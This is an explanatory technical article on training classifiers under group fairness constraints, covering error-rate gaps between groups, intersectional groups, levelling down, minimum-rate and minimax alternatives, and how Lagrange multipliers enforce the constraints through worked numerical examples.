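# Training classifiers under group fairness constraints: limits on performance gaps, Lagrange multipliers and the post-hoc alternatives

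## Unequal error rates between groups, and where they can be corrected

Training under group fairness constraints is a machine learning technique for building classifiers that perform about equally well for different groups of people. A classifier uses what an organisation knows about a case to guess something it doesn't know, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a tweet contains hate speech. Ordinary training minimises the total number of mistakes. Constrained training also limits how far performance for any group may differ from overall performance, to a stated amount. It enforces this limit with numerical weights called Lagrange multipliers, which it adjusts as it runs. Alternative techniques leave training unchanged and alter the finished model.

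Classifiers are trained on labelled examples, which are cases whose true answer is already recorded. A loss function assigns a number to each guess, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the examples. Most classifiers first compute a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, and then compare it with a cut-off. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), gives the standard result that the best cut-off is one half if both kinds of mistake count equally. The average loss is the same whether the mistakes are spread evenly over everyone or all fall on one group.

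Different kinds of mistake have to be measured separately to see whom they affect. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people truly in the positive class whom the classifier labels positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people truly in the negative class whom it labels positive. The term "positive" can cause confusion because it is only a name for one of the two labels. It usually marks the outcome people want in hiring, but often the one they want to avoid in predicting loan default.

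Gaps in these rates occur in real data. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering twenty-eight occupations, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. Their simplest classifier, based only on which words occur in a text, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier got right, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool even more male than the data. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifier did on women relative to men.

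Sex is the protected attribute in this case. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which analysts group people when they measure fairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to hide sex from the classifier by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The gaps shrank and overall accuracy barely changed, but large gaps remained in some occupations. Too many ordinary words correlate with sex for anyone to delete them all. On a sample balanced by sex and occupation, a second classifier still predicted the subject's sex correctly from the scrubbed text about 65% of the time.

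*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) observes that predictors that minimise expected loss generally have different error rates in different groups, so a gap does not mean that somebody trained the model badly. One reason for the gap is that the proportion of people who are actually positive differs between groups. Another, in practice, is that the training data often contain fewer examples of one group.

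### What equality between groups could mean

In an example with 1,000 people in two groups, group A has 800 people, of whom 400 are truly positive. The classifier finds 340 of them, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.85. Group B has 200 people, of whom 40 are truly positive, and the classifier finds 26, a TPR of 0.65. Overall, it finds 366 of 440, a TPR of 0.83. A group's performance deviation is the absolute difference between its performance and overall performance, |φ_g − φ|, where φ is the chosen performance measure, here the TPR. The deviation is 0.02 for group A and 0.18 for group B.

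The deviations are unequal because the overall TPR is an average of the two group rates, weighted by the number of actual positives in each group, and A has ten of every eleven. The overall rate is therefore closer to A's, and the gap of 0.20 splits into a small deviation for A and one ten times as large for B. If each group had 400 actual positives, the same rates of 0.85 and 0.65 would give both groups a deviation of 0.10.

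Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the two criteria that matter most for what follows. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. They offered both as replacements for demographic parity, which disregards the true answer and requires only that the classifier label the same share of each group positive. In symbols, with Y for the true label, Ŷ for the guess and g for the group:

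- demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | g) is the same for every g;
- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g) is the same for every g;
- equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, g) is the same for every g, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. A perfect classifier can also fail it, although it always satisfies equalized odds. In the example, perfect predictions would label 50% of A and 20% of B positive.

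The difference arises because a group's acceptance rate is TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), where π is the share of the group that is truly positive. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) concludes that a change in π alone can break demographic parity but leaves equalized odds intact. If the example were corrected so that both groups had a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10, equalized odds would hold, but the classifier would accept 47.5% of A and 25% of B.

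The predictive values would still be unequal. In A, 340 of the 380 people labelled positive would deserve the label, or 89%, compared with 34 of 50, or 68%, in B. *Classification* contains a proof that when groups differ in their share of people who deserve the positive label, and the classifier makes any false positives, equal error rates and equal predictive values cannot both hold, so someone has to choose between them.

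Critics object that enforcing equal error rates can make a classifier needlessly worse for some group. In the example, missing another 80 of A's true positives would achieve equal opportunity but help nobody in B. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates show who bears the burden of misclassification, often people already at a disadvantage, and that reporting them gives organisations a reason to collect better data and build better models. That seems a stronger argument for measuring error rates than for forcing them to be equal, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that some people would use them only as a diagnostic. The recorded "true" labels may also be unjust. If past managers rated women's work unfairly, equalising true positive rates with respect to those ratings achieves little, and no technique for doing so will correct the ratings themselves.

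### Which groups to compare

Everyone has a sex, a race and an age, so whether a classifier is judged fair depends on which groups the analyst compares. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) formally defines three options. Independent groups are defined by one attribute at a time, such as women, men, white people or people of colour. Intersectional groups fix a value for every attribute, so each person belongs to exactly one, such as white women if the attributes are only sex and race. Gerrymandering groups fix values for any subset of the attributes, so they include the other two kinds and everything between, such as older women of any race.

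With M binary attributes, there are 2M independent groups and 2^M intersectional ones. Gerrymandering groups fix each attribute at one of its two values or leave it open, which gives 3^M combinations. Leaving every attribute open gives the whole population, so that combination is excluded and 3^M − 1 groups remain. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) groups tweets by their authors' gender, age, location and race, which gives 3^4 − 1 = 80 gerrymandering groups.

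| Binary attributes | Independent | Intersectional | Gerrymandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 80 |

The term "fairness gerrymandering" comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). In their example, a population is split evenly by race (black or white) and by sex, with the two attributes independent, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so its acceptance rates are equal by race alone and by sex alone, yet it accepts every black man and no black woman. If the true labels are also independent of race and sex, the true positive rate is 0.5 for each race and each sex, but 1 or 0 for each combination of the two. (Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, unlike Hardt and colleagues.) The example is artificial,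 but they found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

Fairness across intersections does carry over to the larger groups. The TPR for women is a weighted average of the rates for intersections such as white women and women of colour. If each of those rates lies within 0.05 of the overall rate, so does their average. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, and also that the converse fails. It therefore seems that one should always check the intersections.

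There are too many intersectional subgroups and too few people in each. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) counts six typical survey categories for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation, which multiply to 2,520 intersections. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, define up to 5.7 billion subgroups on US census data, far more than the country's population. In finite samples, many intersections are empty.

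Even groups that have members may be too small to measure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit as the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured, and proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain. This part is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. In the example, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.35 for the gap between A and B, so 0.05 of the observed 0.20 counts. If group B were half the size, and the classifier found 13 of 20, the interval would include zero and none of the gap would count, although B's rate would still be 0.65. The smaller group may still be treated unfairly, but twenty people are too few to tell.

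Kearns and colleagues handle the same difficulty by weighting each group's violation by the group's size. Empty groups then have no effect, and tiny ones have little unless their violation is very large. This weakens protection for small minorities, who are often the people the constraints were meant to protect.

### Scoring a model on many groups

With 80 groups there are 80 deviations, and two summaries are in common use. The average violation is the mean performance deviation over all the groups considered; the maximum violation is the largest. For the true positive rate and a set of groups G:

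average violation = (1/|G|) Σ_g |TPR_g − TPR|

maximum violation = max_g |TPR_g − TPR|

In the A and B example, the average violation is 0.10 and the maximum is 0.18. For the classifier that accepts black men and white women, both figures are zero over the four independent groups, but over the eight gerrymandering groups the average is 0.25 and the maximum is 0.5. A violation score therefore means little without knowing which groups it covers. The average and maximum can also differ greatly. Among 80 groups, a single group with a deviation of 0.40 adds only 0.005 to the average. The maximum reflects that deviation in full, which also makes it more sensitive to noise, since the most extreme rate may well come from a group with only a few members.

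A classifier can have a low violation and still be useless, as when it labels everyone positive and so has a TPR of 1 in every group. Comparisons therefore plot fairness against accuracy (or a related score) and look for the Pareto frontier, the models for which no other model is both more accurate and fairer. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy and a maximum violation of 0.18, a second has 88% and 0.05, and a third has 87% and 0.10. The third is off the frontier because the second is both more accurate and fairer. The first and second are both on it, so someone must judge whether the smaller gap is worth losing two percentage points of accuracy. Yang and colleagues trace a frontier for each method by varying how much deviation they allow, which gives a better comparison than one arbitrary setting of each.

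### Data, training or finished model

An organisation that wants a smaller gap can reweight or resample the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the model afterwards. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite an earlier review of 341 studies that counted 123 on changing the data, 212 on changing the training and 56 on adjusting the finished model, with some studies evidently in more than one category. Although training has received the most attention, Kliachkin and colleagues report that there is still no widely accepted method for training deep neural networks with constraints.

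Constrained training minimises the loss subject to a limit on how far each group's performance can deviate. Representation debiasing edits the vector that a model computes from its input. It removes the information that predicts a protected attribute, for example by iterative nullspace projection, and then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors. Group thresholds leave the model and its scores unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. In the example, a lower cut-off for B could raise the number of positives found from 26 to 34 of 40, matching A's rate of 0.85, but it would usually also produce more false positives in B.

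Representation debiasing is hard to place in this scheme. *Classification* treats making representations group-neutral as a change to the data, whereas Subramanian and colleagues call nullspace projection post-hoc because they apply it to the frozen representations of an existing model.

The choice of method depends a good deal on what an organisation has access to. Constrained training requires the raw data and control of the training process, but it can optimise accuracy subject to the fairness condition. Setting separate thresholds for each group works on any model that produces scores, even one bought from a supplier, but whoever applies the thresholds must know each person's group when making the decision. Many people also object to openly using different thresholds for different groups.

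Interventions can also be combined. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) found that combined strategies gave larger average fairness gains on synthetic data, with a modest loss in performance. On a clinical prediction task, some combinations improved both fairness and predictive performance, while others had no effect or made matters worse.

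## Writing equal performance as a constraint on training

Constrained training keeps the usual aim of making few mistakes but accepts only models that perform about equally well for every group. Subramanian and colleagues write the problem as follows:

minimise ℓ(F(x, θ), y) over θ, subject to γ_g |φ_g − φ| ≤ ν for every group g

Here x is the input, such as the text of a tweet, and y is its true label. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, F(x, θ) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the loss. As before, φ_g is performance for group g and φ is performance for everyone. Subramanian and colleagues measure both by the TPR, which makes the constraint an approximate version of equal opportunity. The tolerance ν is the largest deviation the constraint permits. They call it a slack variable, but it is a constant set before training. Dividing both sides by the group weight γ_g gives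 |φ_g − φ| ≤ ν/γ_g, so a larger weight means a tighter tolerance for that group.

The absolute value stands for two inequalities:

γ_g (φ_g − φ) ≤ ν and γ_g (φ − φ_g) ≤ ν

A limit on the absolute gap between a group's performance and the population's can be split into two constraints. One keeps the group from doing much better than the population as a whole, and the other keeps it from doing much worse. A group can break only one of them at a time. Splitting the limit removes the kink that an absolute value has at zero and gives each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier.

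In the A and B example, if both weights are 1 and ν is 0.1, group A passes with a deviation of 0.02 and group B fails with 0.18. If nothing changes for A, the classifier has to find 30 of B's 40 positives instead of 26 for B to pass.

Subramanian and colleagues also try a weight equal to the group's size divided by its number of positives. That gives A a weight of 800/400 = 2 and B a weight of 200/40 = 5, so the same ν of 0.1 allows A a deviation of 0.05 and B only 0.02. One person changes B's TPR by 0.025, so with A's results fixed, B satisfies the constraint only at 34 out of 40, and not at 33 or 35. With these weights, a ν of 0.1 therefore requires the two groups' TPRs to be exactly equal, rather than within ten percentage points.

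They chose this weight because they think a group with few positive examples should have a smaller permitted deviation. But the weight depends on the share of positives, not the number of people. A group of twenty with four positives would also get a weight of 5 and a limit of 0.02, although changing the prediction for one of those positives moves the group's TPR by 0.25. Kearns and colleagues weight violations by group size, which has the opposite effect of being lenient with small groups. Neither choice is obviously right, but it is hard to defend a limit smaller than the change in TPR that one person can cause.

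### From covariance to linear constraints

Researchers put fairness limits into training before anyone wrote them in this form. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) starts from the 80% rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline under which every group's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This ratio is hard to train with because it is a non-convex function of the parameters, so an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution. It also changes only when the decision boundary, the surface that separates yes from no, crosses someone's data point.

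Zafar and colleagues therefore limited a different quantity, the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the boundary:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − z̄) d_θ(x_i) ≤ c

N is the number of people, z_i is 0 or 1 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of the z_i, and d_θ(x_i) is person i's distance from the boundary, negative on the "no" side. For linear models this quantity is convex, and an optimiser can reliably find the best solution.

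The drawback is that c does not measure a gap between rates. Suppose there are two groups of ten people. In the first, nine people lie one unit above the boundary and one lies nine units below it. In the second, nine lie one unit below the boundary and one lies nine units above it. The average signed distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero too, but the classifier accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

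Zafar and colleagues also swapped the objective and the constraint, minimising the covariance while limiting the loss to, for example, at most 5% above that of the unconstrained model. This version suits the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination law, which lets an employer justify some disparity by the need for performance, as long as the disparity is the smallest that the need allows.

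Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, returned to the rates themselves and gave a general form for constraints on them, Mμ(h) ≤ c. The vector μ(h) lists average outcomes of the classifier h, such as TPR_A, TPR_B and the overall TPR. Each row of the matrix M combines them into one inequality, and c lists the tolerances. The weighted constraint from the example becomes four rows:

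- TPR_A − TPR ≤ 0.05
- TPR − TPR_A ≤ 0.05
- TPR_B − TPR ≤ 0.02
- TPR − TPR_B ≤ 0.02

The coefficients in the top row are 1 for TPR_A, 0 for TPR_B and −1 for the overall TPR. Demographic parity and equalized odds fit the same pattern with other averages in μ, so one training procedure can handle all of them. The constraints are linear in the rates, but the rates jump as θ changes, so training a neural network requires surrogates for them.

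Agarwal and colleagues require each average to run over a set of people that does not depend on the classifier. The TPR meets this condition because it averages over the people whose true label is positive, but the share of accepted people whose true label is positive does not, because the model decides whom to accept. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) covers such measures by giving each group's rate a fixed lower and upper bound. When the bound is a fixed number, multiplying both sides by the number of people accepted removes the fraction. For example, if at least 80% of those accepted in B must have a positive true label, then the number accepted with a positive label must be at least 0.8 times the total number accepted in B, which is linear again.

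### Reference rates, ratios and losses

Nothing in the general form says what a group's rate should be close to. Subramanian and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues use the overall rate. An analyst could equally use the plain mean of the group rates, which gives a small group as much influence as a large one. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, instead limit the difference between every pair of groups. With all weights at 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the same classifier from the A and B example passes or fails depending on this choice:

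| Compared with | A's distance | B's distance | Within 0.1? | Inequalities for 80 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate (0.83) | 0.02 | 0.18 | No | 160 |
| Mean of group rates (0.75) | 0.10 | 0.10 | Just | 160 |
| Every other group | 0.20 | 0.20 | No | 6,320 |

The three versions are similar in strength. If every group lies within ν of a common reference, no two groups can differ by more than 2ν. If no two groups differ by more than ν, and the groups cover everyone, each lies within ν of the overall rate. For demographic parity, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) compares its "group-to-center" constraint with an earlier "group-wise" one, and the formulas for the best possible classifier differ only slightly, in one of two terms. Still, a factor of two matters when someone has to state a tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 permits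 a gap of 0.11 between A and B if the reference is the overall rate, and 0.20 if it is the mean of the two groups' rates.

Comparing each group with a common reference requires two inequalities per group, while comparing all pairs of G groups requires G(G − 1) in total. This is a practical reason to prefer a common reference. Equalized odds doubles both numbers. Even with a common reference, the number of inequalities grows quickly. Ten binary attributes define 59,048 gerrymandering groups, which require 118,096 inequalities.

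A limit can also apply to a ratio. If the 80% rule governed TPRs, the classifier in the example would fail, since 0.65/0.85 is 0.76. It would pass if it found 28 of B's 40 positives, two fewer than the difference limit of 0.1 requires. But it would then miss 30% of B's positives and only 15% of A's, a miss rate twice as high for B. Differences don't have this problem, because a gap of 0.15 in hits is also a gap of 0.15 in misses. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, apply their ratio both to the classifier and to a version of it that gives everyone the opposite label. They also prove that for the common criteria a ratio limit is linear in the group rates, just as a difference limit is, so neither is more convenient to use. Ratios seem better suited to rare outcomes, where one group's rate can be double another's even though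 the difference is tiny, as with 2% and 1%.

Another option is to constrain average loss instead of an error rate, as Kliachkin and colleagues do in their benchmark. The usual training losses are smooth, which makes them easy to use with neural networks, but two groups can have equal average loss and different TPRs. Suppose the loss is one point per mistake, and the classifier in the example wrongly accepts 40 people in A and 11 in B. It also misses 60 positives in A and 14 in B, so its error rates are 100/800 and 25/200, which are both 12.5%. The classifier therefore satisfies a constraint of equal average loss, although its TPRs are still 0.85 and 0.65.

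Some classifier always satisfies a set of TPR constraints, whatever the tolerance, because giving everyone the same label, positive or negative, makes all deviations zero for any number of groups. Doing so also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. It does not equalize accuracy, because labelling everyone positive is right for 50% of A and 20% of B. Combinations of criteria can be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate question whether any model can meet all the constraints a user declares.

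Feasibility in this sense guarantees little about accuracy. In the example, labelling everyone negative meets the constraint and makes 440 mistakes in 1,000, so the most accurate classifier that meets it makes at most 440 on these data. How far below 440 it gets depends on the model and the data.

### Levelling down

In the example, missing 80 more of A's positives closes the gap as completely as finding eight more of B's. Both changes reduce every deviation to zero, so the constraint favours neither. Removing the inequality that stops groups from doing too well would not change this, because lowering A's rate also lowers the overall rate that B is compared with.

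Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that it is a normal result of how people enforce group fairness. Parity does not specify the level at which groups should be equal, so the level depends on whatever else the developer optimises, usually accuracy. Changing the decisions about which the model is least confident reduces accuracy the least, and every group has such cases. An accurate solution therefore turns some doubtful refusals into acceptances in the worse-served group and some doubtful acceptances into refusals in the better-served one.

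Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to unnecessary scans. At some point there are too many false alarms to continue, and a gap remains. Developers who insist on parity then have to relabel some white patients as low risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers too. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people without helping anyone, since finding a white patient's cancer does not reduce a Black patient's chance of a diagnosis.

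Mittelstadt and colleagues do accept that levelling down has uses. When a good is scarce, such as university places or sports funding, removing an unearned advantage may be the only way to make room for others. Levelling down can also be a protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. But Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The two cases look alike in a table of access rates, which suggests that the acceptability of levelling down cannot be judged from a performance gap alone. Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers rarely have such a justification, or even notice that they need one, because they report the gap without the rates behind it.

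There is fairly strong evidence that trained models level down, although the studies measure different things. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data. The example tests constrained training because it uses the algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues proposed. Whether they constrained selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, the rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25.0% to 62.5%. These results do not show how much of the advantaged group's loss was avoidable.

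In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) applied a range of published fairness methods to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and compared accuracy for people labelled male and everyone else across thirteen recognition tasks. The methods reduced the gap but lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that had lower accuracy to begin with. All but one also lowered the true positive rate (TPR), even though equal TPRs were the usual goal.

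Their explanation is that large neural networks learn the training images almost perfectly, so error rates on those images are near zero for every group and already meet a fairness condition. The gap appears only on new images. A method can still shrink it by making the model worse overall, since a random classifier is perfectly fair by this measure. Zietlow and colleagues did not test training with adjustable multipliers. The closest method in their comparison added a fairness penalty to the loss. But their explanation applies to any constraint that training enforces only on data the model has memorised.

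Equalized odds adds a difficulty because it also requires false positive rates to match. A developer can always raise B's TPR by accepting more of B, but this also raises B's false positive rate. If the scores are less informative for B, there may be no cut-off that gives B the same combination of rates as A, and the two groups can then match only at a worse combination than A's. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found such a loss when adjusting cut-offs to equalise the odds, with performance falling by a similar amount in every group.

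Something similar can happen outside classification. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta built under a legal settlement to make the audience for certain ads more balanced. The system reduced the variance measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

### How far accuracy resists levelling down

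Constrained training minimises mistakes, so it has no reason to fail 80 people in A if finding eight more in B would add fewer mistakes. But it can still fail some people in A. If scores are accurate probabilities and each group can have its own cut-off, refusing a member of A who is positive with probability p adds 2p − 1 mistakes on average and lowers A's TPR by p/400. Accepting such a member of B adds 1 − 2p mistakes and raises B's TPR by p/40. Close to p = 0.5, both changes add almost no mistakes, so the most accurate solution makes some of each.

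However, B's rate moves ten times as far per person, so most of the adjustment falls on B's cut-off. When B's cut-off has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40, A's has risen only to about 0.51. Accuracy therefore limits levelling down here but does not prevent it. Group A is four times as large, so if scores are equally dense around the cut-off, its small shift still means about one extra refusal in A for every two extra acceptances in B.

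It offers less protection when positives are rare. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, a model that never predicts it is over 99% accurate. Missing patients then barely lowers accuracy, although it is the mistake that matters most. A developer can weight misses more heavily in the loss, but somebody has to choose the weight.

### Minimum rates and the worst-off group

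Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on deviations with a minimum rate for every group:

φ_g ≥ r for every group g

With r at 0.80, the classifier in the example has to find 32 of B's 40 positives, and making A worse doesn't help it do so. Celis and colleagues had already included this constraint as the lower half of their bounds. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue for using it alone and demonstrate the approach on census data. As they raised the minimum selection rate, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Equalizing rates this way usually reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. In a variant, they raised women's rate only to the level that ordinary parity would have given them and left men's decisions unchanged. This kept more accuracy than parity did, but some of the gap remained. They reported these results on training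 data because they found results on new data too noisy to display clearly.

Someone has to choose the minimum rate r, and the constraint doesn't limit the gap between groups whose rates are above r. A model that labels everyone positive also meets any minimum TPR, so the accuracy objective has to prevent that. Accuracy's weakness when positives are rare matters less here, because the minimum already limits misses. The remaining problem is the harm from false alarms, which falls mainly on the group the constraint is meant to help.

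Checking that a classifier meets a minimum rate also takes data. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which trains classifiers on medical images, made its held-out sets large enough to verify a TPR of 70%. For one collection of skin images, that meant reserving 33% of the data for validation and 25% for testing. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit that can enforce minimum rates on validation data, advises developers to focus on each group's performance, where a drop in any group's rate is visible.

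Minimax fairness means choosing the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible, so no minimum performance level has to be set. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument for preferring this to equal error rates. Suppose the best model with equal error rates misclassifies 20% of every group. The minimax model then misclassifies at most 20% of every group, and may do better on some. If it does, the equal-error model achieves equality only by making more mistakes on those groups.

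The argument holds for whichever error rate the developer chooses, but choosing one is difficult. A model can again minimise the highest rate of missed positives by labelling everyone positive. Minimising the highest total error rate avoids this but can hide the disparity at issue. In the earlier case, A and B both had total error rates of 12.5%, so neither group counts as worse off, even though the classifier misses 35% of B's positives and 15% of A's.

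Minimax fairness also limits only the highest group error rate, so other groups' error rates can rise to that level without affecting the result. That level may be high if one group's outcomes are hard to predict. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error under a stated cap, but someone again has to choose a number. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) scores a model by a weighted average of the gap between groups and the performance of the worst-off group, so someone also has to choose the weights.

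A developer can accept all of these replies and still keep limits on deviation. The linear form allows several kinds of inequality at once, so a developer could keep |φ_g − φ| ≤ ν and add a constraint that no group's TPR may fall below its value in the unconstrained model. In the example, A's TPR would stay at 0.85 or above, and B's would have to rise. Zafar and colleagues had already proposed a stricter safeguard, which stops the constrained model from refusing particular people whom the unconstrained model accepted. Raising B's TPR without lowering A's produces more false positives in B, and it is sometimes impossible. A lender with money for a fixed number of loans cannot accept more people from B without refusing some from A.

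## How Lagrange multipliers set the weight of each constraint

A list of inequalities sorts models into those that pass and those that fail, but gradient-based training needs a single number to lower. The Lagrangian provides one by adding the constraints to the loss:

L(θ, λ) = ℓ(θ) + Σ_g λ_g v_g(θ), with v_g(θ) = γ_g |φ_g − φ| − ν

Here ℓ(θ) is the model's average loss. The violation v_g is positive if group g's weighted deviation exceeds the tolerance and negative if it falls below it. The Lagrange multiplier λ_g, which is zero or larger, sets the weight of group g's violation.

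Training looks for parameters that make L small, against multipliers that make it large:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ, λ)

This is the constrained problem in another form. If a model breaks a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier raises L without limit, so the inner maximum is infinite. If a model satisfies every constraint, no term in the sum can be positive, so the maximum is the plain loss, reached when all multipliers are zero. The outer minimisation therefore picks the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy every constraint. Optimization Lab's *Duality*, a set of lecture notes, writes the same problem as the loss plus an infinite penalty for any violation.

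An infinite penalty is no use for training because it is the same for small and large violations. Algorithms therefore usually reverse the order. They fix the multipliers, find the model that minimises L, and then look for the multipliers that make this minimum as high as possible. This is the dual problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that its value never exceeds the lowest loss the constraints allow, because L is at most the loss for any model that satisfies the constraints.

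The constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value if the problem is convex and meets Slater's condition, meaning that some solution satisfies every constraint strictly. Limits on deviations meet this condition because labelling everyone positive keeps the deviations strictly below the limits. Convexity is harder to achieve, and without it the best answer may be a mixture of several models.

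### A gap of 0.20 and a limit of 0.05

Suppose a group's TPR starts 0.20 below the reference rate, the limit is 0.05, and closing the gap by t adds t² to the loss. To keep things simple, the only constraint is that the group must not fall too far behind. The cheapest solution closes the gap by 0.15 and costs 0.0225. The Lagrangian is

L(t, λ) = t² + λ(0.20 − t − 0.05)

For a given λ, the derivative of L with respect to t is 2t − λ, so t = λ/2 minimizes L. The remaining gap is 0.20 − λ/2, which equals 0.05 when λ is 0.3. Substituting this t into L gives 0.15λ − λ²/4, which also peaks at λ = 0.3, with a value of 0.0225. The dual problem therefore has the same answer as the original one.

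In real training nobody knows what closing the gap will cost, so the algorithm has to find the multiplier by trial:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × violation)

The violation is the slope of L with respect to λ, so this rule moves λ uphill. Starting from zero, it produces the following:

| Updates made | λ, step size 1 | Gap | λ, step size 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
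| 1 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.0875 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.069 | 0.6 | −0.10 |

With a dual step size of 1, each update halves the multiplier's distance from 0.3. With a step size of 4, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 0.6 indefinitely unless the updates are damped. At 0.6, the group is 0.10 ahead of the reference and the constraint is satisfied with 0.15 to spare, so the next update returns the multiplier to zero.

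A fixed penalty of 0.2 gives t = 0.1 and leaves a gap of 0.10, twice the limit. A fixed penalty of 0.3 would meet the limit exactly, but only for this cost. If the cost were 2t² instead, the right multiplier would be 0.6, and a fixed penalty of 0.3 would leave a gap of 0.125. The update rule would still reach 0.6, because it depends only on the gap.

### The multiplier as a price

If the limit in the example were 0.25, the initial gap would already satisfy it. The violation would be negative, so every update would push the multiplier down and keep it at zero. More generally, when the dual and the original problem have the same value, L equals the plain loss at the solution, so the terms λ_g v_g add up to zero. None of them can be positive, so each must be zero. A constraint whose violation is negative therefore has a multiplier of zero, a property called complementary slackness.

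The converse is not always true, since a limit of exactly 0.20 would also have a multiplier of zero. But a positive multiplier does mean that the group is exactly at its limit. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* derives this for classifiers with more than two classes. It uses one signed multiplier instead of the two that a pair of inequalities needs, and the sign shows which side of the limit the group is on.

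A multiplier's size measures how fast the loss falls as the limit is loosened. With a limit of ν, the solution in the example has a loss of (0.20 − ν)², and the slope of this at ν = 0.05 is −0.3. For small changes, each extra unit of tolerance therefore lowers the loss by about 0.3 units. Widening the limit to 0.06 lowers the loss by 0.0029, and tightening it to 0.04 raises the loss by 0.0031, both close to the predicted 0.003. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that loosening a limit always lowers the loss by at most the amount predicted from the multiplier, and tightening it always raises the loss by at least that amount.

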